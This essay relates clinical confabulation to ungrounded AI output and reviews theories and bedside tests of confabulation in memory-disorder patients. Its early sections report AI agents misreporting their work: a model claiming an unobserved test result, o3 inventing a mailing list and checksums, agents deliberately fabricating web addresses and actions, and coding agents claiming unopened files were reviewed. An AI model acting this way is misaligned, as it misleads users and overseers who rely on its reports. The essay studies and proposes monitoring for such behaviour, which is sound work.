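# Detecting ungrounded AI output in long sessions: what research on clinical confabulation implies

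## What is clinical confabulation, and what is its counterpart in an AI session?

Clinical confabulation is a symptom of some memory disorders. The patient makes false statements, or acts on false beliefs, without intending to deceive. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described it in 1889 in patients with amnesia (severe memory loss), and doctors have since reported it after burst aneurysms, head injuries and inflammation of the brain. Writers on AI have recently borrowed the word for things that language models make up. Clinicians have spent decades working out which signs distinguish confabulating patients from others with memory loss, and some of that work might help someone judge whether a long AI session has gone wrong.

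Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after an aneurysm burst near the base of her frontal lobes. She was convinced that she worked at the clinic and repeatedly walked out of her therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. Seeing the ward and attending therapy did not change her mind.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a technical and safety report) for its model Claude Mythos 5 describes an AI case. A user wanted help finding bugs in a new feature for storing passwords and access tokens. The model opened a test session to find out what happens when two stores hold credentials with the same name, but then did nothing in it. At turn 139, it nonetheless wrote that the system's choice between the two credentials was "indeterminate", so one customer's requests might use another customer's credentials. Sixty turns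 later, the user asked whether there was any proof. The model checked the test session, found "zero events", and wrote that its wording implied an observation when "we never looked".

One question was enough to correct that claim, whereas the psychiatrist held to hers despite her surroundings. But questioning a model does not always correct a false claim. AI Digest runs the AI Village, an experiment in which several AI agents (models that can operate a computer) pursue a goal together. In 2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, another agent then created an empty file under the list's name, and all four agents searched for the contents for four days while people in the chat repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. o3 even reported checksums (codes computed from a file's contents) for the missing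 files, according to AI Digest's timeline.

Outright invention of this kind looks rare in Anthropic's figures. In 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5, Anthropic counted three in which the model invented key details, 16 in which it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and 41 in which it stated an unverified guess as fact. A Claude model classified the uses, so the counts are rough. Overstatement is far more common on tasks that encourage it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, also finds that overstated success is the most common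 type of unfaithful report, ahead of misreported observations, misattributed evidence and faulty technical explanations.

### Four forms of confabulation

Carers can easily mistake confabulation for lying. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* opens with a 73-year-old man in a nursing home whose carers called him a liar and a troublemaker because he told unfounded stories about the staff. He had had a stroke two years earlier and had marked memory loss, and the article attributes the stories to the brain damage.

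Schnider sorts confabulations into four forms. One is the intrusion, a wrong item in a memory test. For example, if an examiner reads out an altered fairy tale, "Goldilocks and the Four Bears", a patient with Alzheimer's disease will often retell it with the usual three bears.

A momentary confabulation is a false recollection in conversation, usually in answer to a question. Clinicians report this form most often. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who has been married for thirty years but says it has been four months. Asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also false. That second answer is a secondary confabulation, a further false statement used to defend an earlier one against a challenge.

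The psychiatrist had behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. Patients with this form act on their false ideas. They also have amnesia and have lost their orientation, meaning correct knowledge of the current time and of their place, identity and situation. Another of Schnider's examples is a young lawyer who searched desperately for her files because she believed a court was expecting her. Schnider traces the form to damage in or around one region on the underside of the frontal lobes.

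Fantastic confabulations are completely implausible. They are rare and occur in severe confusion, dementia or psychosis. An invented example is a patient who reports having commanded a fleet on the moon that morning.

Even serious forms of confabulation can sound ordinary. In Schnider's cases, the psychiatrist believed that she had patients and the lawyer believed that she had a hearing. Both ideas came from ordinary working life but no longer applied, and a listener who knew nothing of the women's circumstances could have found nothing odd in what they said. Schnider reports that such patients' false ideas mostly go back to real experiences, above all habits. The philosopher Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, describes both fantastic and behaviourally spontaneous confabulations as bizarre and patently false, which fits these cases badly.

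An older and still popular scheme, proposed by Michael Kopelman in 1987, divides confabulations into provoked and spontaneous. Kopelman observed that provoked confabulations are common when amnesic patients take memory tests, and that they resemble the errors healthy people make when a memory has weakened. Intrusions count as provoked. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* uses a broader definition, in which confabulations that answer a direct question are provoked and those that arise without an outside stimulus are spontaneous. Under this definition, most momentary confabulations are provoked and most fantastic ones are spontaneous.

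The psychiatrist's case is hard to classify using Kopelman's distinction between provoked and spontaneous confabulation. Her walking out was spontaneous, but if a therapist had asked where she was going, her reply would have been provoked, and the same false belief lay behind both. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* grants that the distinction may separate different mechanisms, but objects that a number of confabulations fit neither category. Some authors go further and hold that spontaneous confabulation is only a more severe version of the provoked kind. The distinction is of little use for AI, because nearly everything a model writes is a response to some prompt. Schnider's test of whether the patient acts on the false idea is easier to apply to AI, and the agents in the AI Village plainly did act on their false ideas.

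### Sessions and grounding

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece by how well it continues the text so far. This procedure does not require a source. A session is one continuous conversation or agent task, including the user's messages, any documents, results from tools such as web searches or test runs, and everything the model has already written. The context window is the text the model can take into account when it produces its next words.

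Grounding input is any material in a session that can support a claim and did not come from the model, such as a document, a tool result or a user's statement. The model's own earlier sentences are not grounding input, although they are in the same context window and the model continues from them just as readily.

This distinction can blur in long sessions. When a session outgrows the context window, many tools compress the history into a summary and continue from that. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a fault of this sort in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Some commands had timed out before finishing. The summaries recorded their partial output as confirmed results, and later sessions reused these without rechecking them. The AI Village agents, which kept their own memory notes, passed around the 93-person list in much the same way.

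### The choice of word

Most AI researchers call made-up output "hallucination", but many writers now prefer "confabulation", for three reasons that Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) list in *Confabulation*. First, hallucination is a disorder of perception, so the term suggests that a model has senses, or even consciousness. Second, "confabulation" is more neutral towards people with mental illness and signals that there is no malicious intent. Third, healthy people also confabulate when they fill in the details of a half-remembered story, so the word need not imply a disease. Sui and colleagues concede that both words are anthropomorphic, and they cite medical writers who worry about the unwanted associations of "confabulation".

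AI papers do not use "confabulation" consistently, either. *ReFACT* (2025), a test set for scientific errors, describes a usage in which the word covers fluent, plausible text with subtle inaccuracies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for answers that stay wrong no matter how the model is run, typically because the training data lacked the information. If the model has the knowledge and still answers wrongly, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion", after the mistake people make when they say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark although they know it was Noah. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) is closer to the clinical usage. It borrows the procedure of provoked confabulation and collects people's answers to questions they cannot answer. Rates of "confabulation" are therefore hard to compare across these papers.

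Calling a model's ungrounded output "confabulation" does not establish that the model is sincere. Patients who confabulate believe their stories, which is why clinicians do not call it lying. Whether a model believes what it says is an open question in each case, and sometimes the record suggests that it does not. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports 64 cases in which agents expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, giving fake web addresses or describing actions they had never taken. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

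The other is that patients and models go wrong by the same mechanism. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) makes this claim, calling the parallel between Korsakoff patients and language models "formal" rather than metaphorical. It supports the claim with a table of matching properties, but the matches are loose. One row pairs "Patient believes the memory" with "Output is fluent and confident", but a belief is different from a style of writing. Another row lists damage to the hippocampus, a structure that stores new memories, as the root cause in patients, but Schnider reports that such damage is often absent in patients who confuse reality.

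For models, the plainer term "ungrounded generation" is safer. It means stating something as fact without an adequate source for it, either in the session or in the model's training.

### A made-up statement can be true

That definition does not require falsity. Most clinical definitions do, and two philosophers of memory think this is a mistake. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, argues that the same confabulatory process can produce a false result or, occasionally, a true one. Similarly, a hallucination that happens to match what is really there is still a hallucination. Bernecker considers a patient who has lost access to the facts of his own life and, when asked his age, happens to give the right number without remembering it.

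Michaelian and Bernecker disagree about what should replace falsity in the definition of confabulation. Michaelian holds that confabulations come from an unreliable process. Bernecker holds that they lack the proper causal dependence on an earlier representation of the event. He also rejects a third proposal, that confabulations are poorly justified memory claims, because some genuine memories are poorly justified and some confabulations are well justified. Ungrounded generation is closest to this third proposal. The proposal may well fail as a theory of memory for Bernecker's reasons, but it is easier to apply to a transcript, because a reader can look for a sentence's source but cannot inspect its causal history inside the model.

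In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic does not report whether the naming collision was real. If a later test had found it, the sentence at turn 139 would have been true but still ungrounded, and the user would still have had no reason to rely on it. A grounded statement can also be false. Michaelian mentions people who relearn their past from an inaccurate diary and repeat its errors. Similarly, when a model takes a wrong date from a contract, its statement is grounded but false, and the error is in the contract.

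### Which support a monitor can see

A model can draw on the session or on what it learned in training. For example, its statement that water boils at 100 °C at sea level is well supported even if no document in the session contains that fact. A session monitor, a person or program that checks the transcript for unsupported claims, can directly check only for support within the session. If the monitor finds none, the model may have invented the claim or may have learned it in training.

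Claims about the session itself are easier to judge. Training data can't show whether a test ran this afternoon, so if the transcript contains no such run, the claim that it passed has no support. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) supports this for agents whose tools break down. A monitor can mechanically detect fabrications that leave a trace in the tool outputs, but it largely misses those based on incomplete data. For example, if a tool returns only part of a table and the agent reports a total, the figure is consistent with everything in the session. DeepSeek fabricated least overall in that study, but it still did so in 27.2% of the runs in which a tool returned only partial data.

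Citations are even harder to check, because a real source can be described falsely. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model almost never fabricates citations but occasionally misrepresents what the cited work found. To catch this, a reader has to know the field or read the cited paper.

### Three proposed warning signs, and how to score them

Checking sources is slow, so a faster signal based on the transcript alone would help. One candidate is the output-to-grounding ratio, the amount of text a model has written divided by the amount of grounding input it has received, such as documents and tool results. A model that has written 6,000 words from 300 words of grounding input has a ratio of 20. A ratio that high raises the concern that the input cannot support everything the model wrote.

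A second candidate is a change of register, or style of language, such as from tentative to solemn. Invented material may come in a different style from reported material.

The third is uncorrectability, which means keeping or repeating a claim after good evidence against it appears. Clinical writers disagree about how far this is part of confabulation. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes confabulating patients as greatly resistant to being confronted with the truth. Bernecker treats resistance to counterevidence as essential to delusions but not to confabulations.

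Two numbers describe how well any such sign works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the sign catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. Imagine ten sessions, four with an invented claim and six without. The four have output-to-grounding ratios of 20, 12, 9 and 4; the six have 10, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The result depends on where one draws the line:

| Flag every session with a ratio above | Sensitivity | Specificity |
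| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| 8 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| 3 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

AUROC doesn't require choosing a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Four cases and six non-cases make 24 pairs. The case has the higher ratio in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

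The chance that a flagged session contains an invention also depends on how common inventions are, so these figures alone don't determine it. In Anthropic's sample, three of 886 uses contained an invention. A sign with the sensitivity and specificity in the middle row of the table would catch about two of the three and wrongly flag about 147 other uses, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, where more than half of all runs misled the user about incomplete work, about four in five of the same sign's flags would be correct.

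## What goes wrong in the brain when a person confabulates?

Many patients with severe memory loss never confabulate, so rival theories agree that memory loss alone can't be the cause. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, studied 16 patients with severe amnesia, six of whom acted on false ideas. One of the six, a 58-year-old woman, packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not been fed yet, though all her children were adults. The researchers gave the patients three recognition tests, which measure whether a person has stored new material at all. The six did about as well as the other ten, and some of the six scored in the normal range.

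Something else must go wrong as well, and there are six main proposals for what it is.

| Account | What goes wrong besides the memory loss | What one should then find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap-filling | The patient covers a hole in memory with an invention, perhaps to avoid embarrassment | Answers to questions that nobody could answer |
| Executive failure | The patient also has trouble planning, switching between tasks and holding back wrong responses | Worse scores on tests of these abilities than other amnesic patients get |
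| Reality filtering | The brain fails to signal that a memory does not belong to the present | Confusion between what is familiar from before and what is happening now |
| Strategic retrieval | The patient accepts whatever comes to mind without checking it | Errors on any subject, including fairy tales |
| Temporal consciousness | Habits and routines pass for single events | Similar false statements about the past, the present and the future |
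| Motivation | Wishes shape what the patient remembers | A tilt towards pleasant or flattering content |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers testing them on different forms of confabulation.

### Do patients fill gaps?

Early psychiatrists wrote of "confabulations out of embarrassment", and the American Psychiatric Association's 1994 diagnostic manual still described confabulation as a way of filling gaps in memory. The idea is plausible, but hardly anyone had tested it before 1996.

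Schnider and colleagues wrote a questionnaire of 30 questions, half of them about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?" Nobody can remember the answers to these, so a patient with a general urge to fill gaps in memory should make them up. Five of the six patients who acted on false ideas took the test, and they answered an average of 3.2 of the 15 fake questions, compared with 1.1 for other amnesic patients and 0.8 for healthy people. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.50, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time).

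A test like this with five patients could easily miss a real effect. The average of 3.2 is also misleading, because two patients gave nearly all the answers and two gave none. So a patient can act on false ideas without any general urge to fill gaps.

Sixteen years later, a group under the same laboratory head got a result that seems to point the other way. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) gave amnesic patients a similar set of fake questions and a separate questionnaire about their own lives, their surroundings and general knowledge. They measured momentary confabulation by counting false answers to the second questionnaire. Patients who answered more of the fake questions, such as who Princess Lolita was, also tended to give more false answers about real matters (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect). They conclude that some momentary confabulations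 do fill gaps.

Both results can hold because they concern different forms of confabulation. The 1996 comparison was about patients who act on their false ideas, whereas the correlation is about false answers in conversation. When Nahum and colleagues repeated the 1996 comparison, they also found that fake answers did not distinguish the patients who acted on their confabulations from the rest (P = 0.28).

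The correlation is also weaker than it looks. Only 15 patients have scores on both questionnaires, and 11 of those answered no fake questions. One of the other four was the study's only fantastic confabulator, a man who said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy. He had the highest score on both questionnaires. Recalculating the correlation from the listed scores without him gives about 0.30. Patients also very rarely confabulated on the questions in the second questionnaire to which the right answer was "I don't know", which is hard to reconcile with a strong urge to fill gaps. The review *Confabulations (II)* calls the early gap-filling models outdated. This may go slightly too far for momentary confabulation, but the evidence for those models is thin.

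### Is it memory loss plus poor executive control?

Executive functions are the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and suppress a wrong response. They depend heavily on the frontal lobes, which are damaged in many patients who confabulate. Psychiatric Times describes a "dual-lesion" hypothesis that patients confabulate only if they have both frontal damage and amnesia. Some patients have stopped confabulating as their executive functions recovered.

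For momentary confabulation, the 2012 study supports this account quite well. The patients took a test in which they first connected numbers in order, then alternated between numbers and letters. The extra time they needed for the second part measures how easily they switch between tasks. In a statistical model, this extra time accounted for 70% of the variation in momentary confabulation. Patients who needed more extra time also answered more of the fake questions, so poor switching may cause both kinds of false answer, and what looks like gap-filling may have little to do with gaps in memory. However, the self-described spy was also extremely slow on this test, which probably inflates the 70% figure.

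Executive dysfunction explains confabulation much less well in patients who act on their confabulations. In a 1996 study, these patients scored no worse than other amnesic patients on any executive test. In a 2012 study, they were slower at switching, but their slowness did not help predict this kind of confabulation once the researchers accounted for delayed recall and a test of giving up false expectations. The link is also uncertain in dementia, where *Relationships Between Confabulations and Mental Time Travel in Alzheimer’s Disease* cites studies that find no relationship between confabulation and executive function.

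Contrary to what they expected, Schnider and colleagues found that patients who produced more intrusions, or wrong words in a memory test, also tended to recall more right ones and did better at listing words on demand. One woman who had been in a car accident produced 37 intrusions, yet she was fully oriented and never confabulated in conversation. The researchers suggest that such patients search hard through a poor memory and bring up wrong items along with right ones. The 2012 study did not replicate this link, but it confirmed that intrusions are unrelated to acting on false ideas.

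### The two-run picture task

If patients who act on confabulations store new material, plan, and switch between tasks about as well as other amnesic patients, they may be worse at telling which of their memories apply now. Schnider and colleagues built a task to test this.

1. The patient sees 120 line drawings, one at a time, for two seconds each. Eight of the drawings keep coming back, so 40 of the 120 showings are repeats. At each drawing the patient says whether that exact picture has already appeared in this run.
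2. An hour later the patient does a second run. The examiner says to forget the first one and to answer "yes" only to pictures that repeat within the new run.
3. The second run contains the same drawings, but a different eight keep coming back. (Later versions simply put the same series in a new order.)

A feeling of familiarity is enough to answer correctly in the first run, because only the repeats are familiar, but in the second run everything is familiar. Suppose a drawing of a kettle appears for the first time in the second run. The correct answer is "no", but the drawing looks familiar because the patient saw it an hour ago. A patient who can't tell whether they saw it then or in the current run will say "yes".

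A correct "yes" to a repeat is a hit, and a "yes" to a picture's first showing in that run is a false positive. The score for temporal context confusion is

TCC = FP2/Hits2 − FP1/Hits1

where FP stands for false positives and the numbers stand for the runs. Dividing by hits allows for differences in how well people recognise repeats and how readily they say "yes". Subtracting the first run removes ordinary recognition errors, leaving the increase that comes from the earlier run.

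Gilboa and colleagues (2006), in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations*, used the task to compare confabulating patients with healthy people. Their group averages give these scores:

| Group | Run 1: false positives/hits | Run 2: false positives/hits | TCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy people | 3.18/38.18 = 0.08 | 7.27/34.82 = 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Confabulating patients | 7.25/34.25 = 0.21 | 26.50/29.75 = 0.89 | 0.68 |

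(The confabulators' individual scores average 0.66. An average of ratios usually differs a little from a ratio of averages.) The patients recognised most repeats in both runs, but their false positives more than tripled in the second run.

In the 1996 study, all five tested patients who acted on false ideas scored higher than all the other participants, while the remaining amnesic patients did no worse than healthy people. The score was not related to intrusions. Schnider concedes that it may predict less well among patients who have the same cause of brain damage but differ in how bad their memory is, which matters for its use as a diagnostic test.

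### The reality filter

Schnider explains these results with reality filtering, the idea that the healthy brain marks memories that do not belong to the present. When healthy people do the second run, pictures that are familiar but new to the run produce a distinctive electrical signal over the front of the head after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Signals connected with recognising a picture come later, at around 400 to 600 milliseconds. So the brain sorts a memory as current or not current before the person knows what the memory is of.

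If the signal fails, any thought feels as if it is about the present. The patient may then store the thought as an experience. This would explain why some confabulating patients later remember things they only talked about as if they had lived through them.

The filter appears to depend on the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the region on the underside of the frontal lobes. In monkeys, damage there impairs extinction, the ability to stop responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward. The region also has many cells that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider proposes that the human brain uses this old signal more broadly, to label thoughts that don't apply to present reality. The hospitalized psychiatrist kept expecting patients who were never there and did not learn from their absence.

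Nahum and colleagues tested this directly. Patients repeatedly guessed which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. Sometimes the disk did not appear, which meant that it had moved to the other face. When this happened, patients who acted on their confabulations stayed with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other amnesic patients.

A drug experiment also provides some evidence. Cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, normally stop firing briefly when a reward fails to come, so too much dopamine should weaken the filter. In a hard version of the picture task, healthy people made more false positives after taking a drug that raises dopamine than after taking one that blocks it.

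*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* raises two objections to Schnider's filter. The first is that 200 to 300 milliseconds is too short to verify a memory such as having had dinner at a restaurant last night. This seems to misread the proposal, since the filter does not verify what a memory contains. The second, more serious objection is that the picture task involves confusion between events less than a day apart, whereas the 58-year-old woman confused the present with a time decades earlier. No experiment has shown that these are the same problem. The best evidence that they are is that individual patients' scores on the task return to normal as their confabulations stop.

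Damage to the region does not reliably produce the disorder, either. Two of the 1996 patients had orbitofrontal damage but never acted on false ideas, and Schnider reports that only a minority of people with such damage suffer lasting confusion about reality. Nearly all of that minority eventually recover, and nobody knows how.

Schnider uses the filter to explain why patients confuse reality, not to explain all confabulation. Only a fairly small share of the patients who give false answers in conversation have a faulty filter.

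### Accepting whatever comes to mind

The psychologists Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa place the failure later, when a person judges what a memory contains. Sometimes a cue brings up a memory automatically. At other times a person has to search deliberately and compare the result with what else they know, which is called strategic retrieval. On Moscovitch and Gilboa's account, confabulating patients have lost much of this ability, so they accept the first idea that comes to mind as a memory. Henry, the man who claimed to have been married for four months, had four children, and he should have noticed the mismatch if he was checking his memories properly.

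The two accounts make different predictions about topics unrelated to the patient's present situation. If the trouble lies in checking content, patients should also make mistakes about history or familiar stories, and some do. Moscovitch's confabulating patients gave more wrong details than others about both personal and historical events, and Gilboa's patients did the same when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories.

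Gilboa and colleagues also ran a recognition experiment in which patients judged whether events from their own lives had happened. Only the confabulators accepted implausible events. A recognition test shows the patient the item, so the error must come from accepting it rather than from a poor search. The picture task can't reveal this error, because patients really did see every picture in the second run an hour before. It tests whether they confuse the earlier run with the current one.

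Some evidence counts against extending this account to everyone. Nahum and colleagues point out that some patients with extremely severe confusion about reality make no errors about general knowledge. Recordings from healthy people also suggest two separate checks. Noticing that a picture only resembles an earlier one produces a signal at about the same time as the reality filter's, but with the opposite polarity. Schnider allows that both checks may fail in some patients, which is probably the most sensible reading of the evidence.

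A third kind of check is source monitoring, the ability to tell whether a memory comes from an event, imagination or something one heard. The psychologist Marcia Johnson proposed that confabulators lack this ability. But when her group tested a confabulating patient, he or she did no worse at it than patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate. Poor source monitoring may contribute to confabulation, but it isn't sufficient to cause it.

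Most current accounts include some failure to check what comes to mind, but they disagree about which check fails and when. The neurologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba, who co-wrote *A neurophenomenological model*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that such theories treat the frontal lobes as a small person inside the head who inspects memories and passes only the true ones. This objection has some force against vague accounts of "monitoring", but less against theories based on a signal that fires when an expected event fails to occur, because such a signal doesn't require an inspector.

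### Why these particular stories?

In studies by Dalla Barba's group, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or implausible. In most, the patient mistook a habit for a particular event. Hospitalized patients who are asked what they did yesterday often say they went to work or had dinner at home. When a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome was asked how her illness began, she said that she had had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor.

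Dalla Barba uses the term "temporal consciousness" for the awareness that lets people remember their own past, know where they are in the present and foresee their own future. It normally draws on records of single events. In confabulating patients, those records are lost or inaccessible, so it draws on more durable knowledge of routines instead, and a routine feels to the patient like something that happened once. This mistake should affect their sense of the past, present and future, and they do make false statements about what they did yesterday, where they are today and what they will do tomorrow.

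In one experiment, Dalla Barba's group tested the idea fairly directly by showing people some items once and others four times, then asking them to tell the two apart. Confabulating patients, unlike other amnesic patients, mistook repeated items for ones they had seen once.

Some plausible confabulations don't come from any habit, though. One of Dalla Barba's patients told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted. There was no such friend, and nothing suggests that the patient regularly visited neurology departments. The 2015 version of the theory proposes that, when no habit fits, the hippocampus supplies the best available explanation of the patient's situation. This accounts for the case, but it also makes the theory harder to test from the content of confabulations.

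The psychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou gives wishes a larger role. For the doctoral thesis *Confabulation: Constructing Motivated Memories* (2005), Fotopoulou studied 13 patients with severe confabulation. One said the president of the United States had visited him and they had discussed golf as equals. Another, on a hospital ward, said that "this hotel is actually not that bad". In the experiments, confabulations tended to be pleasant. When patients retold emotional stories, their errors were self-serving, and neither memory loss nor executive failure explained the bias.

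Some confabulations are unpleasant. One woman in the thesis said that rats had been in her room, but she had dreamt this the week before. One of Nahum's patients believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly. So wishes can't be the whole explanation, and Fotopoulou doesn't claim that they are. The thesis proposes that frontal damage removes a brake on emotional associations, so the injury causes the confabulation and motives influence its content.

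Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether emotion affects the filter itself. Nineteen healthy people did the two-run task with pleasant and neutral photographs. The pleasant photographs did have an effect, producing slightly more errors and a different electrical response, but the signal linked to reality filtering was just as strong for both kinds. This result has little bearing on Fotopoulou's main claim, because a bias in what patients remember doesn't require a bias in the filter. It does suggest that a healthy filter is no more likely to let through a pleasant thought than a neutral one. Liverani and colleagues add that the everyday duties confabulating patients try to carry out are not obviously pleasant.

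These results are compatible if one process determines which ideas come to mind and another determines whether the patient takes them as real. Habits and wishes could both affect the first process. Schnider similarly suggests that gap-filling may influence what patients say, even though a failed filter leads them to act on it.

### Does confabulation need a working hippocampus?

Researchers disagree about whether confabulation results from damage to a specific part of the brain. Dalla Barba counts more than 20 brain regions where damage has accompanied confabulation and concludes that the disorder has no specific site. Schnider reports that every known patient with a limited injury who acted on confabulations had damage to the rear inner orbitofrontal cortex or to regions directly connected with it. Much of the disagreement arises because Dalla Barba includes every form of confabulation,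 not just the kind patients act on. That doesn't explain all of it, because he also cites spontaneous confabulation in patients whose orbitofrontal region was undamaged.

Dalla Barba and Schnider disagree more sharply about the hippocampus. Dalla Barba holds that it produces the experience of personal time, so confabulation requires at least part of it to be working. In his view, a patient whose hippocampus is completely destroyed on both sides loses the personal past and future and has nothing to distort. He cites a review of 79 cases of confabulation, none with damage to the hippocampus. Schnider replies that even extensive hippocampal damage does not protect against confabulation. In his view, the state of the hippocampus determines how much a patient can store, not whether the patient confuses reality.

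Schnider and Dalla Barba both cite the young lawyer who searched for her files. She had limbic encephalitis, an inflammation that often affects the hippocampus. Schnider lists her case among those showing that the damage can be very great. Dalla Barba points out that the inflammation was pronounced on the left but only mild on the right, so part of the hippocampus may still have been working. He answers other apparent counterexamples similarly. In one, the hippocampus was relatively spared, and in another, nobody had documented complete destruction on both sides.

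Schnider's cases show that a patient can confabulate with a badly damaged hippocampus, but they don't refute the narrower claim that some of it must survive. Dalla Barba and his co-author say one finding that would count against their view is convergent evidence that patients confabulate after complete destruction of both hippocampi, which is a demanding condition for any counterexample to meet. Even if the narrower claim is right, it would not show that the hippocampus generates the false stories, because a patient may need to retain some information in order to confuse it.

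## Which bedside signs separate confabulating patients from other patients with memory loss?

A sign can help with diagnosis even if nobody agrees on why it works. Nahum and colleagues made the fullest comparison of signs, giving the same patients tests from several rival theories. The 29 patients were in hospital for rehabilitation after a first brain injury. All had severe memory loss, and none was acutely confused.

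Ten of the 29 patients had behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, meaning they acted on their false ideas and were disoriented. Five of the ten repeatedly tried to leave the unit to go to work. Another tried to leave for the airport because he thought he had to catch a plane, and a woman prepared for dinner guests who weren't coming. The other 19 patients didn't clearly act on false ideas, although many of them also gave false answers when questioned. A useful sign must distinguish between these two groups. Distinguishing confabulating patients from healthy people is much easier, but it is of little use on a ward where everyone has memory loss.

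### The tests

The orientation test had 20 questions, five each about the patient's identity, the place, the situation and the time. Questions included the patient's eye colour, the floor they were on, why they were in hospital and the day of the week. Healthy people get at least 16 right. The ten confabulating patients averaged 9.3 and the others 16.6.

The researchers counted false answers on Dalla Barba's confabulation questionnaire, answers to questions about things that don't exist, and intrusions (words that weren't on the list) when patients recalled a word list. They also tested memory, digit span (how many digits a person can repeat), fluency with words and designs, the ability to suppress a habitual response, and switching between tasks.

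Two further tasks measured reality filtering. The two-run picture task gives the score for temporal context confusion (TCC). In the reversal-learning task with two faces, a missing disk means that the patient should switch to the other face.

Each patient did 120 trials of the face task, in two blocks of about six minutes each. The disk went missing after four to six correct choices, and the examiner had explained beforehand that this meant the patient should switch faces. The confabulating patients failed to switch 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other 19 patients. Those 19 also had amnesia, so forgetting the rule is unlikely to explain the difference. The groups differed much less in how often they abandoned a face that still had the disk, so the confabulating patients' main difficulty was learning from the absence of an expected outcome.

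### How well each sign separates the groups

Nahum and colleagues report a statistic called the Mann–Whitney U for each comparison. To get it, one pairs every confabulating patient with every other patient and counts the pairs in which the scores point the wrong way, with ties counting as half. U therefore converts directly into an AUROC:

AUROC = 1 − U/(n1 × n2)

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of patients in the two groups. For example, groups of 10 and 19 patients make 190 pairs, so a U of 4.5 gives an AUROC of 1 − 4.5/190, or 0.98. The AUROCs below are calculations from the paper's figures. The group sizes vary because some patients missed some tests.

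| Sign | Confabulating patients / others | U | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor orientation | 10 / 19 | 4.5 | 0.98 |
| Staying with the old face after the disk fails to appear | 10 / 18–19 | 11 | 0.94 |
| TCC on the picture task | 10 / 18–19 | 21 | 0.88–0.89 |
| False answers on the confabulation questionnaire | 7 / 12 | 17.5 | 0.79 |
| Intrusions in word-list recall | 9 / 18 | 56.5 | 0.65 |
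| Answers to questions about things that don't exist | 7 / 18 | 45 | 0.64 |

The man who believed he was a spy mostly stayed in bed, so he didn't clearly act on his stories. The paper says that its comparisons leave him out, but the published values for orientation, intrusions and fake questions match its list of patients only if he is among the 19. He was as disoriented as the confabulating patients, with 11 right answers, and he accounts for most of the overlap between the groups on orientation. Without his answers, the AUROC for the confabulation questionnaire would be about 0.87.

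A doctor needs a cutoff as well as an AUROC. Flagging everyone with 12 or fewer correct orientation answers would catch nine of the ten confabulating patients and wrongly flag one patient, the self-described spy. Flagging everyone below 16, the lowest healthy score, would catch all ten but wrongly flag four of the 19.

False answers to questions are less useful for separating confabulating patients from the others. All 19 patients who took the confabulation questionnaire gave at least one, so a single false answer has no diagnostic value in this population. One man who acted on his false ideas gave only one false answer. The questionnaire separates the groups partly because it includes questions about orientation. Without these, the groups no longer differed significantly (P = 0.11), and the AUROC fell to about 0.73.

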